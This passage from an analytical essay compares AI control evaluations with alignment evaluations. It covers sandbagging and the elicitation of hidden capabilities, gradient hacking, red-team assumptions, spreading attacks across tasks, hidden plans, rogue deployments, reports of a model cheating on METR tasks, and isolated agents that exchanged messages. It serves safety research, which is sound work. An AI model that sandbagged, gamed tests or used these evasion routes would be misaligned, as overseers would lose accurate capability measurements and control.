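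That is encouraging as a training method, but training what a model says can also change what auditors find inside it. A company that trains its coding agent to talk about honesty may also get more reassuring readings from the agent's internals. In this experiment, the readings reflected a real improvement. It is unknown whether they would be accurate for a model that was only pretending. Researchers would need a model they knew was pretending to test this.

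## Whether testing brings out all that a model can do

Although researchers have no model that they know to be scheming, they can make one that sandbags by training it to do badly unless its instructions contain a password. The gap between its scores with and without the password shows how much ability it is hiding. These experiments matter most for control, because a control evaluation limits the risk only if the model attacks as well in the test as it ever could. If the coding agent can hide a flaw from reviewers nine times in ten, but does so only once in a hundred times during the red team's test, the company will deploy it behind safeguards that do not work.

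Advocates and critics of control first disagree about how well evaluators can keep a model from performing below its ability. Advocates trust elicitation, which means using prompting, tooling or training to bring out the most a model can do. Critics answer that nobody can observe the true limit of a model's ability, so a low score could always mean either that the model lacks the ability or that testing failed to bring it out. In an early set of experiments, *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025) concluded that capability evaluations are vulnerable to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

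### What a developer has to argue

In January 2025, Clymer broke down the case for elicitation step by step in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* He treats a capability as an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. For the coding agent, the measure might be how many hidden flaws it gets into the company's software each month. Evaluators choose the measure, build a test task that resembles the real danger, bring out the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate from the result.

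To defend the elicitation step, a developer has to show one of two things:

- sandbagging is unlikely, or
- training exposes any sandbagging, and also removes what it exposes.

Training exposes sandbagging if a model that would hold back in the test would also hold back during training, where the evaluators can correct it. Training removes the sandbagging only if holding back also lowers the model's reward and training actually changes behaviour that lowers reward.

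Clymer did not think the models of early 2025 could sandbag in a targeted way. He suggested that a developer could offer evidence that a model cannot think of sandbagging as a strategy, that its scores fit the trend set by earlier models, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as an honest model would. A sandbagger has trouble faking the last two, because its uneven scores may attract attention if it holds back on only a few important tasks, and it has to withstand all the engineers trying to make it more useful if it holds back on everything. It doesn't face this dilemma with abilities that nobody knows how to predict. Clymer's example is a model's ability to manipulate its own activations to fool a probe, where a poor score would surprise no one.

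Developers can no longer rely much on models being too simple to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that leading models already had many of the abilities needed to sandbag, including changing their behaviour under evaluation and imitating less capable systems. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it saw substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. So developers now need the argument from training, although neither finding shows that a released model has sandbagged a dangerous-capability test.

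### Ordinary ways for training to fall short

Hubinger's main worry about supervised training was gradient hacking. Clymer worries more about "boring failures", which need no cunning from the model.

Evaluators may have too few tasks. Suppose they collect ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five chosen at random, and test it on the other five. The model might hold back on only one of the ten, such as colluding with copies of itself. There is an even chance that this task is in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on the task it sandbags. A random split guards against this only if there are many tasks of every important type.

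The training tasks may also differ from the test tasks. Evaluators sometimes choose this on purpose, because training a model directly on a skill can create that skill. Clymer thinks even GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, could learn to misbehave whenever a certain date appeared in its prompt. But the less the training resembles the test, the more easily the model can hold back only in the test. Even when the tasks match, a model learning from demonstrations continues text that somebody else wrote, while in the test it continues its own, and it may be able to tell the difference.

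Training a model on demonstrations may not bring out its full ability if the demonstrators are worse at the task than the model is. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models trained to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. After training on high-quality demonstrations, the locked models came close to full performance on every task except writing critiques of code, and 512 examples did not work much better than 4. After training on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, they outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below what they could do with the password. Developers do not always have demonstrators better than the model they are testing. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after training it on demonstrations from an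 earlier Claude.

Even an expert demonstrator may teach the wrong method. In one test of research engineering, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so a model trained to copy a careful engineer might do worse than one that keeps its own approach. Clymer adds that there are a great many ways to hide a message in ordinary text, and people may be unable to guess which suits a particular model. Reinforcement learning lets a model search for its own methods, but it may miss the good ones if there are too many to try.

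There are also reasons for optimism. "Do not hold back" is a simple rule, so a model should need few examples to learn it, much as a few examples are enough to stop a model refusing requests. Elicitation need not be perfect if the company leaves a margin of safety. Clymer concludes that how well it works is "a messy empirical question", and he recommends repeating the sort of experiment that Greenblatt and colleagues ran with different kinds of sandbagging. Such experiments can only show that training recovers abilities somebody has already seen, because researchers cannot lock an ability behind a password if the model has never displayed it to anyone.

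### An audit of five models

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a contest in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. A model called Cedar held back on many kinds of task, and one called Oak held back only on hacking exercises. The other three were harmless.

In the first round, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' output, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than the expected result of tossing a coin. They caught Oak, but accused all three harmless models and missed Cedar. They wrote that they were confident Cedar was the only one of the five that anyone should deploy.

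In the second round, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They took a single question, had a stronger model write a correct answer, and trained on that demonstration repeatedly. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors changed their verdict on it. They also cleared one of the harmless models. But they withdrew their accusation against Oak. They had trained it only on other kinds of task, which didn't affect its hacking, and they ran out of time before they could try a hacking demonstration. They ended the round with two of five verdicts right.

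After the contest, Taylor and colleagues ran the missing test, and Oak's hacking score rose by 35 percentage points. One correct demonstration was therefore enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models, as long as it came from the task on which the model was holding back. Demonstrations from other tasks also worked on Cedar (one science question improved its hacking score by 17%), but they did almost nothing for Oak. This is the gap in coverage that Clymer described, because on tasks where Oak already did its best, there was no sandbagging for training to remove.

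A higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Oak's password improved its hacking score by only 13 points, so the demonstration must have taught it something as well. Some harmless models improved too, by as much as 10 points on reasoning and science questions. Most models' scores at noughts and crosses rose to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

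These false alarms are a serious problem for someone trying to catch a sandbagger, but they hardly matter to a control evaluator. The control evaluator needs a score that does not understate the model's ability, and does not need to know whether the model was hiding that ability or had never learned to use it. Taylor and colleagues accordingly suggest that developers prioritize removing sandbagging over detecting it. An alignment evaluator cannot skip detection, because the aim is to find out whether the model held back on purpose. The audit thus supports the advocates' view that control evaluators have something easier to establish, at least where they can write a correct demonstration of the dangerous task.

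The auditors also had better evidence than they used. In the first round, a deception probe gave Cedar high scores across many tasks, but they did not trust it. They had some reason for doubt, because on Oak the probe gave no higher scores when the model was sandbagging than when the password was present. Even on Cedar, it indicated more deception when the model played noughts and crosses well than when it blundered. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites other work that found that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly between types of deception.

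Adding random noise to a model has an equally mixed record. The noise may disrupt the sandbagging more than it disrupts the ability. Tice and colleagues (2025) recovered the full performance of one large model this way in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. When Taylor and colleagues tried something similar, the best noisy version beat the original by an average of about 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they were not, a real difference but too small to rely on.

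Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may reveal its abilities more easily than one that sandbags for its own reasons and adapts when evaluators try to stop it. It may also be harder to detect, because it has learned to underperform without reasoning about it in its chain of thought. Both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and every task had a clear right answer. The study had one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too small a sample to calculate a general success rate.

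The restriction to tasks with clear right answers may matter most in practice, because nobody can write a reference answer for an open-ended research project. Evaluators would have to use reinforcement learning or hope that training on other tasks carries over, which it failed to do with Oak.

### How hard is it to resist training?

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models built to resist reinforcement learning can do so, although supervised training on examples quickly recovered their hidden capabilities.

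The essay *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that this second kind of training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is hard to resist. It draws on research into tamper resistance, in which developers try to make models keep their safety properties through further training. A sandbagger would similarly have to keep its ability hidden while evaluators train it. The researchers have large advantages because they control the whole training process and can adjust the model's weights directly to make it resistant, while the sandbagger can act only through its own activations and output. Yet several hundred steps of further training consistently undo a leading tamper-resistance method. If people who set out to build a resistant model cannot do it, a model of about human ability is unlikely to make itself resistant.

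Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *TamperBench* that current defences against tampering largely fail under systematic testing. This result is worrying for anyone who publishes a model's weights but reassuring for control evaluators.

The essay admits that its argument covers only supervised training on tasks with known answers, and a model not much cleverer than the researchers. The argument would be weaker if tamper resistance improved, and existing methods of adding it may simply be poor. A hidden aim might also form early in a model's training, whereas researchers usually add resistance at the end. One commenter suggested that a model might resist reinforcement learning in a way that left it in a state later supervised training could not change. Evaluators who stop after ten training steps also cannot rely on evidence that resistance breaks down within several hundred.

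Still, control arguments sometimes need this narrow result. Another commenter had worked on a safety case in which an untrusted model checks another model's work. The case used supervised training to set an upper bound on how well a model can recognise its own output, but it did not rule out gradient hacking.

Evaluators may not need to train the model at all. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's activations when it was answering honestly with those when it was holding back. They found the direction in which the two differed and, at a few layers, set the activations along it to their honest value. In eleven locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as supervised training did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction, and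 a direction found with school science questions also brought out answers the models were withholding in other subjects.

The pairs are hard to get. Le and colleagues had honest examples because they knew what switched the sandbagging off. With a suspected schemer, evaluators would have to find an occasion when it was really trying. They could not reuse a direction found in another kind of sandbagger, because the direction differed between models that had learned to hold back through prompts, supervised training and reinforcement learning. The method also failed completely on one harder type of model, in which the suppression returned after each adjustment.

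### Three scores for one model

Measuring ability is difficult even when a model seems to be trying. METR's standard measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is different from how long the model can run without stopping. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

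GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depends on how METR treats those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
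| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. An attempt in which the model copies the answer does not show whether it could have done the work, so counting the attempt as either a success or a failure requires an assumption about the model's ability. Discarding such attempts avoids that assumption but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

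METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It used other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly more capable than its rivals. That is a sensible fallback for an ordinary model, but it would be weaker for one suspected of sandbagging, which might deliberately score low enough to match the trend.

Estimates of a model's abilities can also change when the model has not behaved unusually. In January, METR (2026) switched to a new set of tasks and new testing software. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

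Control evaluators can avoid part of this problem. A hostile model is not bound by any rules, so they can usually count an underhanded attack as a success. The exception is an attack that exploits a flaw in the test and would not work in the real deployment. Training can make such attacks more common, since it may teach the model to reward hack. Evaluators would then have to discard the model's best results, and they still would not know how well it could attack using methods that work in deployment.

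Control arguments also depend indirectly on general measures of ability. A company needs these measures to decide which models are weak enough to trust as checkers, and whether an agent has improved so much that the whole evaluation should be repeated. Outside measurements may not be available in time. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may measure some models late or not at all.

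### What 3,000 failed attacks can show

A worked example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on elicitation. Suppose the red team has the coding agent attempt 3,000 independent attacks, and every one fails. If each attack had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.001. The evaluators can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 0.1%. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.)

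Now suppose there is a 5% chance that elicitation failed completely, so that the 3,000 trials reveal nothing about what the agent can do. In the worst case, all its real attacks would then succeed. The worst-case probability that an attack succeeds becomes

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%, which is fifty times the figure from the trials alone. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt about elicitation. If the red team ran 30,000 trials and they all failed, the total would fall only to 5.0%. If the evaluators could instead reduce their doubt from 5% to 1%, it would fall to 1.1%.

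Redwood guesses that a measured risk of 1% might really be 5% to 20%. In the same formula, that corresponds to a chance of about 4% to 19% that the evaluation has failed completely, for any reason.

The calculation simplifies a good deal. Elicitation can fail in part, and if that halved the agent's success rate in testing, the limit would be 0.2% instead of 0.1%. An agent that had hidden its ability might still fail at half its real attacks, which would reduce the 5.1% to about 2.6%. The red team's extra knowledge and tools might lower it further. But if the 3,000 trials were variations on one bad idea, they would not be independent and would justify much less confidence. The sum also adds a confidence limit, the 0.1%, to a degree of belief, the 5%. The result is the danger from a single attack by a hostile agent, not the chance of a disaster over a year.

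The 5% also has to be the probability of sandbagging that the evaluators assign after seeing the results, because they would expect an agent that was sandbagging completely to fail every time. Suppose they started at 5% and thought that an agent doing its best had an even chance of failing all 3,000 times. Seeing it fail every time should raise their estimate to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 9.5%.

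No experiment so far can establish how often elicitation fails. Taylor and colleagues used demonstrations to restore the performance of two sandbagging models out of two. By the same arithmetic, the failure rate could still be as high as 78%. Adding the eleven models on which supervised training worked for Le and colleagues would lower that to about 21%, if it made sense to pool the results. To show with 95% confidence that elicitation fails less than 5% of the time, researchers would need to succeed on 59 models in a row, all holding back in the way a real schemer would.

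## Whether the simulated attacker is at least as dangerous as the real model

Even perfect elicitation shows only what the simulated attacker can do with the knowledge, memory and help evaluators give it. A real scheming model might have more time or think of an attack the red team missed. When Filan interviewed Shlegeris and Greenblatt in 2024, he asked why anyone should expect people to match an AI that may be smarter than them and is probably good at different things.

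The red team does not have to predict what the model would do. Greenblatt wants red teams to look for the best attack that any AI could carry out, and to worry less about what a hostile AI would come up with. He compares them to cryptographers, who look for the best way to break a cipher and ignore the psychological quirks of the people who might attack it. If the best attack fails, it doesn't matter whether the model would have thought of it, but it is hard to know whether the red team has found the best attack.

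### Seven assumptions in the attacker's favour

In his essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris lists seven things that his work on control often assumes about a hostile model:

- It is always trying to subvert the safeguards.
- It is very good at working out how to do so, and can do this without leaving any readable reasoning.
- All its running copies follow one coordinated strategy.
- It knows exactly which safeguards the company uses.
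- It knows a lot about the kinds of task it will receive.
- Its copies can always settle on the same secret signal without discussing it.
- It can attack at any rate it chooses, even one as low as once in 10,000 tasks.

These assumptions about the attacker are conservative, and the rules of the test give the red team, which stands in for the real model, most of the assumed advantages. The red team may study typical tasks, practise against some of the safeguards and calculate how often to attack.

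Shlegeris thinks all seven items on the list could be true, or nearly true, of some model that safeguards could still contain. He expects that schemers far more powerful than the list describes will come later. Training against scheming might make the list more accurate, because it tends to remove clumsy schemers and leave competent ones.

It would be better to find out which of the seven are true than to assume them all, but Shlegeris doubts that anyone can. Training a model to attack at a steady rate or to agree on a signal might create the ability being tested. Planning is hard to test for a different reason. Defeating a set of safeguards might take only a few insights, and once evaluators have trained a model to use those, they have no new ones left to test whether it could find such insights by itself. He thinks that without substantial research advances, evaluators can do little better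 than guess from the model's general performance.

As mentioned earlier, worst-case evaluations tend to undervalue cheap safeguards, and they can even make a useful one look worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheap safeguard stops 90% of attacks by schemers that lack one of the seven abilities and none by schemers that have them all. If 70% of the attacks come from the less able schemers, the safeguard stops 63% of all attacks, but a worst-case evaluation would still score it at zero.

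Shlegeris thinks this happens to behavioural testing before deployment, as well as to untrusted checkers and some probes. A worst-case control evaluation treats the model as hostile whatever the behavioural tests show, so it gives no credit for a good result on them.

The red team's methods can also overstate the danger. Shlegeris warns that if the red team can use automated search to find weak points and then teach them to the stand-in, the stand-in may become much more capable than anyone should realistically expect the real model to be. A company that rejects a deployment on that evidence may be giving up useful work for no gain in safety.

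### When knowledge of the safeguards matters

It is conservative to assume that the coding agent knows the safeguards, as long as the company gives the red team the same knowledge. This holds even though an agent that doesn't know them might attack where a better-informed one would have given up, because the evaluators already assume that the agent attacks.

It becomes necessary to assume the opposite, that the agent does not know, if the company's safety case relies on secrecy. Balesni and colleagues suggest keeping the details of safeguards secret so that models cannot adapt to them over time. This is sensible as an extra precaution, but it is risky to depend on it. Suppose attacks succeed 0.75% of the time when the stand-in does not know the safeguards and 10% of the time when it does (again, invented numbers). If s is the probability that the real agent finds out, the chance that an attack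 succeeds is

(1 − s) × 0.75% + s × 10%

To keep this below 1%, the company needs s to be below about 2.7%, so it has to be more than 97% sure that the agent will not learn the secret.

Shlegeris gives several reasons to doubt that a company could be so sure. Models learn from news reports and published papers, which may describe a company's safeguards or how they have failed. The company may also teach its model about its software and its strategic situation to make the model better at its job. Employees of technology companies also learn such things, and much of this knowledge would be hard to hide from them. The model may notice the effects of some safeguards, and it could guess others by working out what a sensible company would do.

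These are reasons to think that a model could find out about the safeguards, but they don't show how much any particular model knows. The company could ask the model to describe the safeguards. If it described them correctly, the company would have to stop relying on secrecy. A wrong answer would be much weaker evidence, because a scheming model could pretend not to know.

In the interview with Filan, Shlegeris was more hopeful. He said there was no particular reason for AIs to know the details of how a company monitors them, and he counted this among the red team's advantages. The two positions are compatible, since a model may know some of the safeguards and not others. But the interview shows that secrecy can matter even when the red team has full knowledge of the safeguards, because evaluators who expect that knowledge to make up for the model being cleverer still need the model to lack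 it.

### Plans that develop from task to task

Evaluators can simulate coordination by giving every copy of the stand-in the same plan before the test begins. This captures much of what coordinated copies could do, because copies that have already agreed on everything do not need to communicate. But the plan cannot change in response to what happens during the test. A deployed agent might do a little on Monday, notice what the reviewers question, leave itself a note, and try something different on Tuesday.

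If every test task starts afresh, the simulated attacker cannot carry anything from one task to the next, however good its plan is. The evaluators then rely on the stateless-planning assumption, which is that the real model also carries no plan, memory or message between tasks beyond what the evaluation allowed for. They need this assumption because, if it is false, the real model can do something the red team never tried.

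The difference could be large. Suppose the safeguards catch 98.5% of attacks that the coding agent completes within a single task. An attack spread over 20 tasks might look more innocent at each step. If the safeguards had a 2% chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, the whole attack would go unnoticed with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

If they had a 20% chance of noticing each step, the figure would be about 1.2%, and the agent would gain nothing by spreading out its attack. The evaluators can't tell from the single-task result which of these is closer to the truth, so they would have to test the whole effort.

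Clymer's advice to divide up the work of AI systems is based on this point. He writes in his essay for Redwood Research that control is tractable in large part because untrusted AI systems are "time-bound". Companies can also tighten the time limit by resetting their agents regularly, so the limit depends on how they use the model.

Companies also have a reason to loosen the limit, because agents that can work for longer are more useful. METR (2026) reported in June that current agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Even if a company wipes such an agent's memory after every task, the agent can do weeks' worth of human work before each wipe.

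Wiping the model's memory may not be enough, either. Balesni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent expects future copies of itself to find useful information in the long-term record of its actions. Shlegeris describes another possibility, in which one copy writes down a disguised plan and the company later trains the model on it without noticing. Every later copy would then know the plan even if its memory had been wiped.

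Shlegeris suggests that the copy might do its planning in a short-lived rogue deployment, where agents run without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though they could not have made them highly robust. A small, short-lived deployment might be enough to write down a plan.

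According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July. The stateless-planning assumption would therefore have been false for those agents. A control evaluation that gave them a shared plan in advance but no way to communicate while they worked could have underestimated what they could do together.

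*On requiring very good capability evaluations*, a sceptical essay, goes further and argues that developers need to control the whole system of agents, or a single agent that acts over a long time. It compares this to a company whose managers set incentives they think are good, and whose employees end up committing crimes by following them. None of these people need be malicious, and examining them one at a time might not reveal the problem.

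The essay also describes how a system could get better at evading safeguards without any agent remembering anything. If a company retrains its model after each alarm and keeps whichever version does the most work without setting off alarms, it may be selecting for models that evade the safeguards. The author is extremely uncertain whether such effects matter over short periods. Still, this problem could remain even if the company ruled out notes and messages between its agents.

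The stateless-planning assumption is at least easier to investigate than a model's intentions. A company can search its records for messages that should not exist and check whether anything survives a reset. It may miss messages the agents have disguised, but if it finds any, it knows the evaluation has left something out.

### The red team's advantages

Balesni and colleagues give four reasons why the necessary assumption about the red team, that it is better than the model at subverting the safeguards, is plausible for now:

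- The red team can learn from failed attacks and try again.
- It can use knowledge that the model does not have, such as the company's security protocols.
- It can use tools that the model does not have, such as a search engine.
- It can get help from weaker AI models that the company trusts.

Greenblatt told Filan that the red team's working conditions also give it an advantage over a schemer. Its researchers can spend all their time on the problem, take notes and run experiments openly. A schemer would have to experiment in secret, and its first real attack would have to work better than anything the red team had found after many attempts.

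This argument depends on the model getting only one chance. Balesni and colleagues point out that some safeguards correct suspicious behaviour quietly, without raising an alarm, so failed attacks could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose each attack has a 0.75% chance of succeeding and the model can make 100 independent attempts before anyone notices. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9925¹⁰⁰ ≈ 53%

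The model does not need to remember its earlier attempts for this to work. If it does remember them, it can also learn from them, as the red team does. The company also has to stop the model after catching it. Greenblatt called this "the basic hope".

The red team's advantage in thinking time depends on how the model reasons. The model has little opportunity to plan an attack unseen if it has to write out most of its reasoning, and much more if it can think for long periods in a form nobody can read. In 2024, Greenblatt thought it about 60% likely that AIs would come to do much more unreadable reasoning. He expected developers could handle this by limiting what AIs could do with such reasoning, for example by checking an AI's output before it reached other AIs or the outside world.

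These are good reasons to think the red team is stronger, but they don't reliably demonstrate it. Balesni and colleagues found that such a demonstration was lacking, and they say it is unclear whether the assumption could hold at all for sufficiently capable models.

Evaluators could get some evidence by giving the model the same documents and tools as the red team and asking it to propose attacks. If it found a serious attack that the red team had missed, they would know that the red team was not stronger in every respect. If it found none, it might be a worse planner or might be sandbagging. Redwood Research has tested how well models plan ways to subvert safeguards, but Shlegeris presents this as a departure from his usual approach of assuming the worst.

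### Why a better plan does not make up for worse execution

An advocate might reply that the red team's help with planning leaves a large margin for error. Whether it does depends on how good the model's own plans would be. Let q be the chance that a plan gets past the safeguards if the model carries it out well, and let e be the chance that the model does carry it out well on a particular task. Then

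P(success) = q × e

The red team supplies the plan, so it can raise q. But the stand-in has to adapt the plan to each task by itself, and e depends on how well it adapts the plan.

Suppose the red team's plan is excellent, with q = 0.9, but the stand-in carries it out well on only 2% of tasks, perhaps because it is sandbagging or the plan doesn't suit it. The measured success rate is 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8%. If a real schemer has a worse plan, with q = 0.5, but carries it out well on 20% of tasks, it would succeed 10% of the time. The red team could not have corrected this underestimate by planning better, because even a flawless plan, with q = 1, would have raised the measured rate only to 2%.

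The red team's planning protects evaluators most when the model is a poor planner. If the schemer's own plan had q = 0.05, it would succeed 1% of the time, and the measured 1.8% would overstate the danger. As the model's plans approach the best possible, that protection disappears, and any weakness in the stand-in's execution makes the deployment look safer than it is.

### Models that plan better than people

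Once a model can plan better than human experts, the red team's plan may be worse than the one the model would have used. This changes the status of one assumption on Shlegeris's list, that the model is very good at planning. Evaluators implement this assumption by having people do the planning, so they can grant the model only as much skill as those people have. The assumption is conservative while the red team plans better than the model. Once the model is the better planner, the evaluators are assuming that it has no better plan than theirs, which is a necessary assumption.

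Shlegeris argues that the change may not matter much at first. He thinks it is usually not very hard to plan against the safeguards he expects companies to use, and that someone with an IQ of 140 who knows mathematics and game theory can often think of a near-optimal strategy in less than an hour. If so, even a much cleverer planner would have little room to improve on it. This argument is persuasive if people already know all the important kinds of attack, but less so if a model might find a new kind, because a strategy close to the best known one could still be far less effective than one nobody has considered.

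*On requiring very good capability evaluations* raises the concern that models may already be superhuman in areas that evaluators have not thought to examine. Its example is working out what a writer is like from a piece of text, a skill that might help a model persuade people.

One reply from the control side is that evaluators need to match only the abilities a model can use in its first attack. The model may have superhuman abilities that neither it nor anyone else can use yet. During the attack, it would also have to use its abilities without obviously doing anything wrong, possibly without writing out its reasoning. This is a fair answer to the worry that people will someday discover better ways to bring out a model's abilities.

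In the same reply, the commenter disputes the example about persuasion and doubts that current models understand writers better than the writers' own colleagues do. Another commenter answers that a single superhuman strategy that works in one dangerous situation would be enough, even if the model didn't understand people better in every way or wasn't more persuasive in general, and that evaluators could easily miss it. They might not know what information the model would need to use the strategy, and so might leave that information out of the test.

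A red team that was clearly stronger than the model in one evaluation may not be stronger than the next model. How long its lead will last is uncertain, but evidence from early 2026 suggests that evaluators should not rely on an old comparison. METR judged that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust, but it expected this to change substantially within months. That judgement was about AI companies' real safeguards and did not compare the agents with any red team.

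Balesni and colleagues propose letting the red team keep submitting attacks after deployment, with a judge who could pause the deployment if a submission was serious enough. This would correct some mistakes in the original evaluation, but only if people find the attack before the model uses it. They are least likely to do so when the model plans better than they do.

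## How to compare the two lists of assumptions

The table lists the main assumptions of each approach, including two that nobody has shown to be true, that a red team plans better than the model it imitates (control) and that a well-behaved model isn't pretending (alignment). "Tested" means that somebody has gathered direct evidence for or against the assumption. "Not testable now" means that no current method could confirm it, although an incident could still show it to be false.

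| Evaluation | Assumption | Role | Status | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The developers have foreseen every serious harm | Necessary | Not testable now | In part, independent teams looking for harms the developers missed |
| Control | The test tasks resemble real opportunities for harm | Necessary | Testable | The same attacks on the test copy and on the real safeguards |
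| Control | Elicitation brings out the model's full ability | Necessary | Tested on models trained to hold back, with mostly good results | Models that hold back in other ways, and open-ended tasks |
| Control | The red team's attacks are at least as good as the model's | Necessary | Not testable now | In part, asking the model for attacks the red team missed |
| Control | The model carries no plan or message between tasks beyond what the test allowed for | Necessary | Testable; false for OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Searches for unexpected messages, and checks after each reset |
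| Control | Any AI model used as a safeguard deserves trust | Necessary, unless the red team controls it too | Testable for weak models, not for strong ones | Thorough tests of whether the checking model could scheme |
| Control | Reviewers and safeguards go on working as they did in the test | Necessary | Testable | Simulated attacks repeated over months |
| Control | The model is always trying to subvert the safeguards | Conservative | Not testable now | No test needed |
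| Control | The model knows the safeguards | Conservative, unless the safety case relies on secrecy | Testable in part | Asking the model to describe them |
| Control | Copies of the model can agree on a secret signal without discussing it | Conservative | Not testable now | No test needed |
| Behavioural test | The test situations cover real use | Necessary | Tested on a few measures, with mixed results | Comparing predictions with behaviour after release |
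| Behavioural test | The model is not behaving well just for the test, or waiting for a better chance | Necessary | Not testable now | A reliable way to detect suspicions and plans the model does not write down |
| Behavioural test | The model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour | Necessary where testers judge by it | Tested; less true of GPT-6 Astra than of GPT-5.6 Sol | Cases where testers already know what the model did |
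| Behavioural test | Misbehaviour is common enough to appear in the sample | Necessary | Testable for random failures, not for those that need an unknown cue | Larger and more varied samples |
| Behavioural test | Later use and training do not make the model worse | Necessary | Testable | Repeating the tests on every version |
| Behavioural test | The temptations are stronger than those in real use | Conservative, if the model believes in them | Testable in part | Comparing them with records of real work |
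| Interpretability audit | The model represents any hidden aim in a readable form | Necessary | Tested for some unspoken intentions, not for a schemer's aims | A confirmed schemer |
| Interpretability audit | Tools that find planted aims also find aims nobody intended | Necessary | Not testable now | A confirmed schemer that nobody built |
| Interpretability audit | Training has not made the internals look better than they should | Necessary | Testable in part | Audits of a model known to be pretending |
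| Interpretability audit | If the auditors find nothing, there is nothing to find | Necessary | Not testable now | A measured rate of missed schemers |
| Interpretability audit | False alarms are rare | Needed to act on an alarm, not to trust a clean result | Tested, with mixed results | Counting alarms on ordinary work |
| All three | Nobody steals the model or secretly alters it | Necessary | Testable in part | Hired experts trying to break in |

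### Why a count misleads

Besides the assumption all three share, the table lists seven necessary assumptions for control evaluations, five for behavioural tests and four for interpretability audits. Someone else could divide the same material differently. The auditors' assumption that finding nothing means there is nothing to find largely restates their other three, so all four could be written as one. The assumption about the red team could be split into three, about its plans, its knowledge and its number of attempts.

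Dividing an assumption does not change how likely it is to hold. If A consists of two parts, then

P(A) = P(part 1) × P(part 2, given part 1)

If someone is 90% sure of assumption A, and A divides into two independent and equally likely parts, they must be about 95% sure of each part. But people often give every assumption on a list the same high probability, however finely the argument is divided. At 95% each, an argument divided into two independent assumptions looks about 90% likely to be sound, while the same argument divided into ten looks about 60% likely. A developer could exploit this habit by leaving a doubtful assumption undivided.

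Conservative assumptions should not enter the calculation. Suppose the evaluators assume that the coding agent is hostile, although they think there is only a 5% chance that it is. Multiplying their confidence in the safety case by 5% would make the argument look almost worthless just because they made a cautious assumption.

For the necessary assumptions, how likely each one is to hold matters more than how many there are. Five independent assumptions with a 95% chance each all hold with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Two independent assumptions with a 70% chance each both hold with probability 0.7², or 49%. At 95% each, the probability that all hold drops below 49% only when there are at least fourteen independent assumptions.

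Assumptions in a safety case are seldom independent, but some limits apply however they are related. If f is the chance that an assumption fails, then

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The probability that all the assumptions hold is lowest when no two ever fail together, because the failures then cover as many cases as possible. It is highest when the other assumptions fail only in cases where the least likely one also fails, and it then equals the probability of that least likely assumption.

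| Argument | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five assumptions at 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| Two assumptions at 70% | 40% | 49% | 70% |

In this example, the argument with the longer list is more likely to be sound, however the assumptions in each list depend on one another, because its lowest possible probability is higher than the other argument's highest. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for control or alignment. They also give only the chance that an argument is sound, and a deployment may do no harm even if the argument for it is unsound.

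### Can anyone put numbers on the assumptions?

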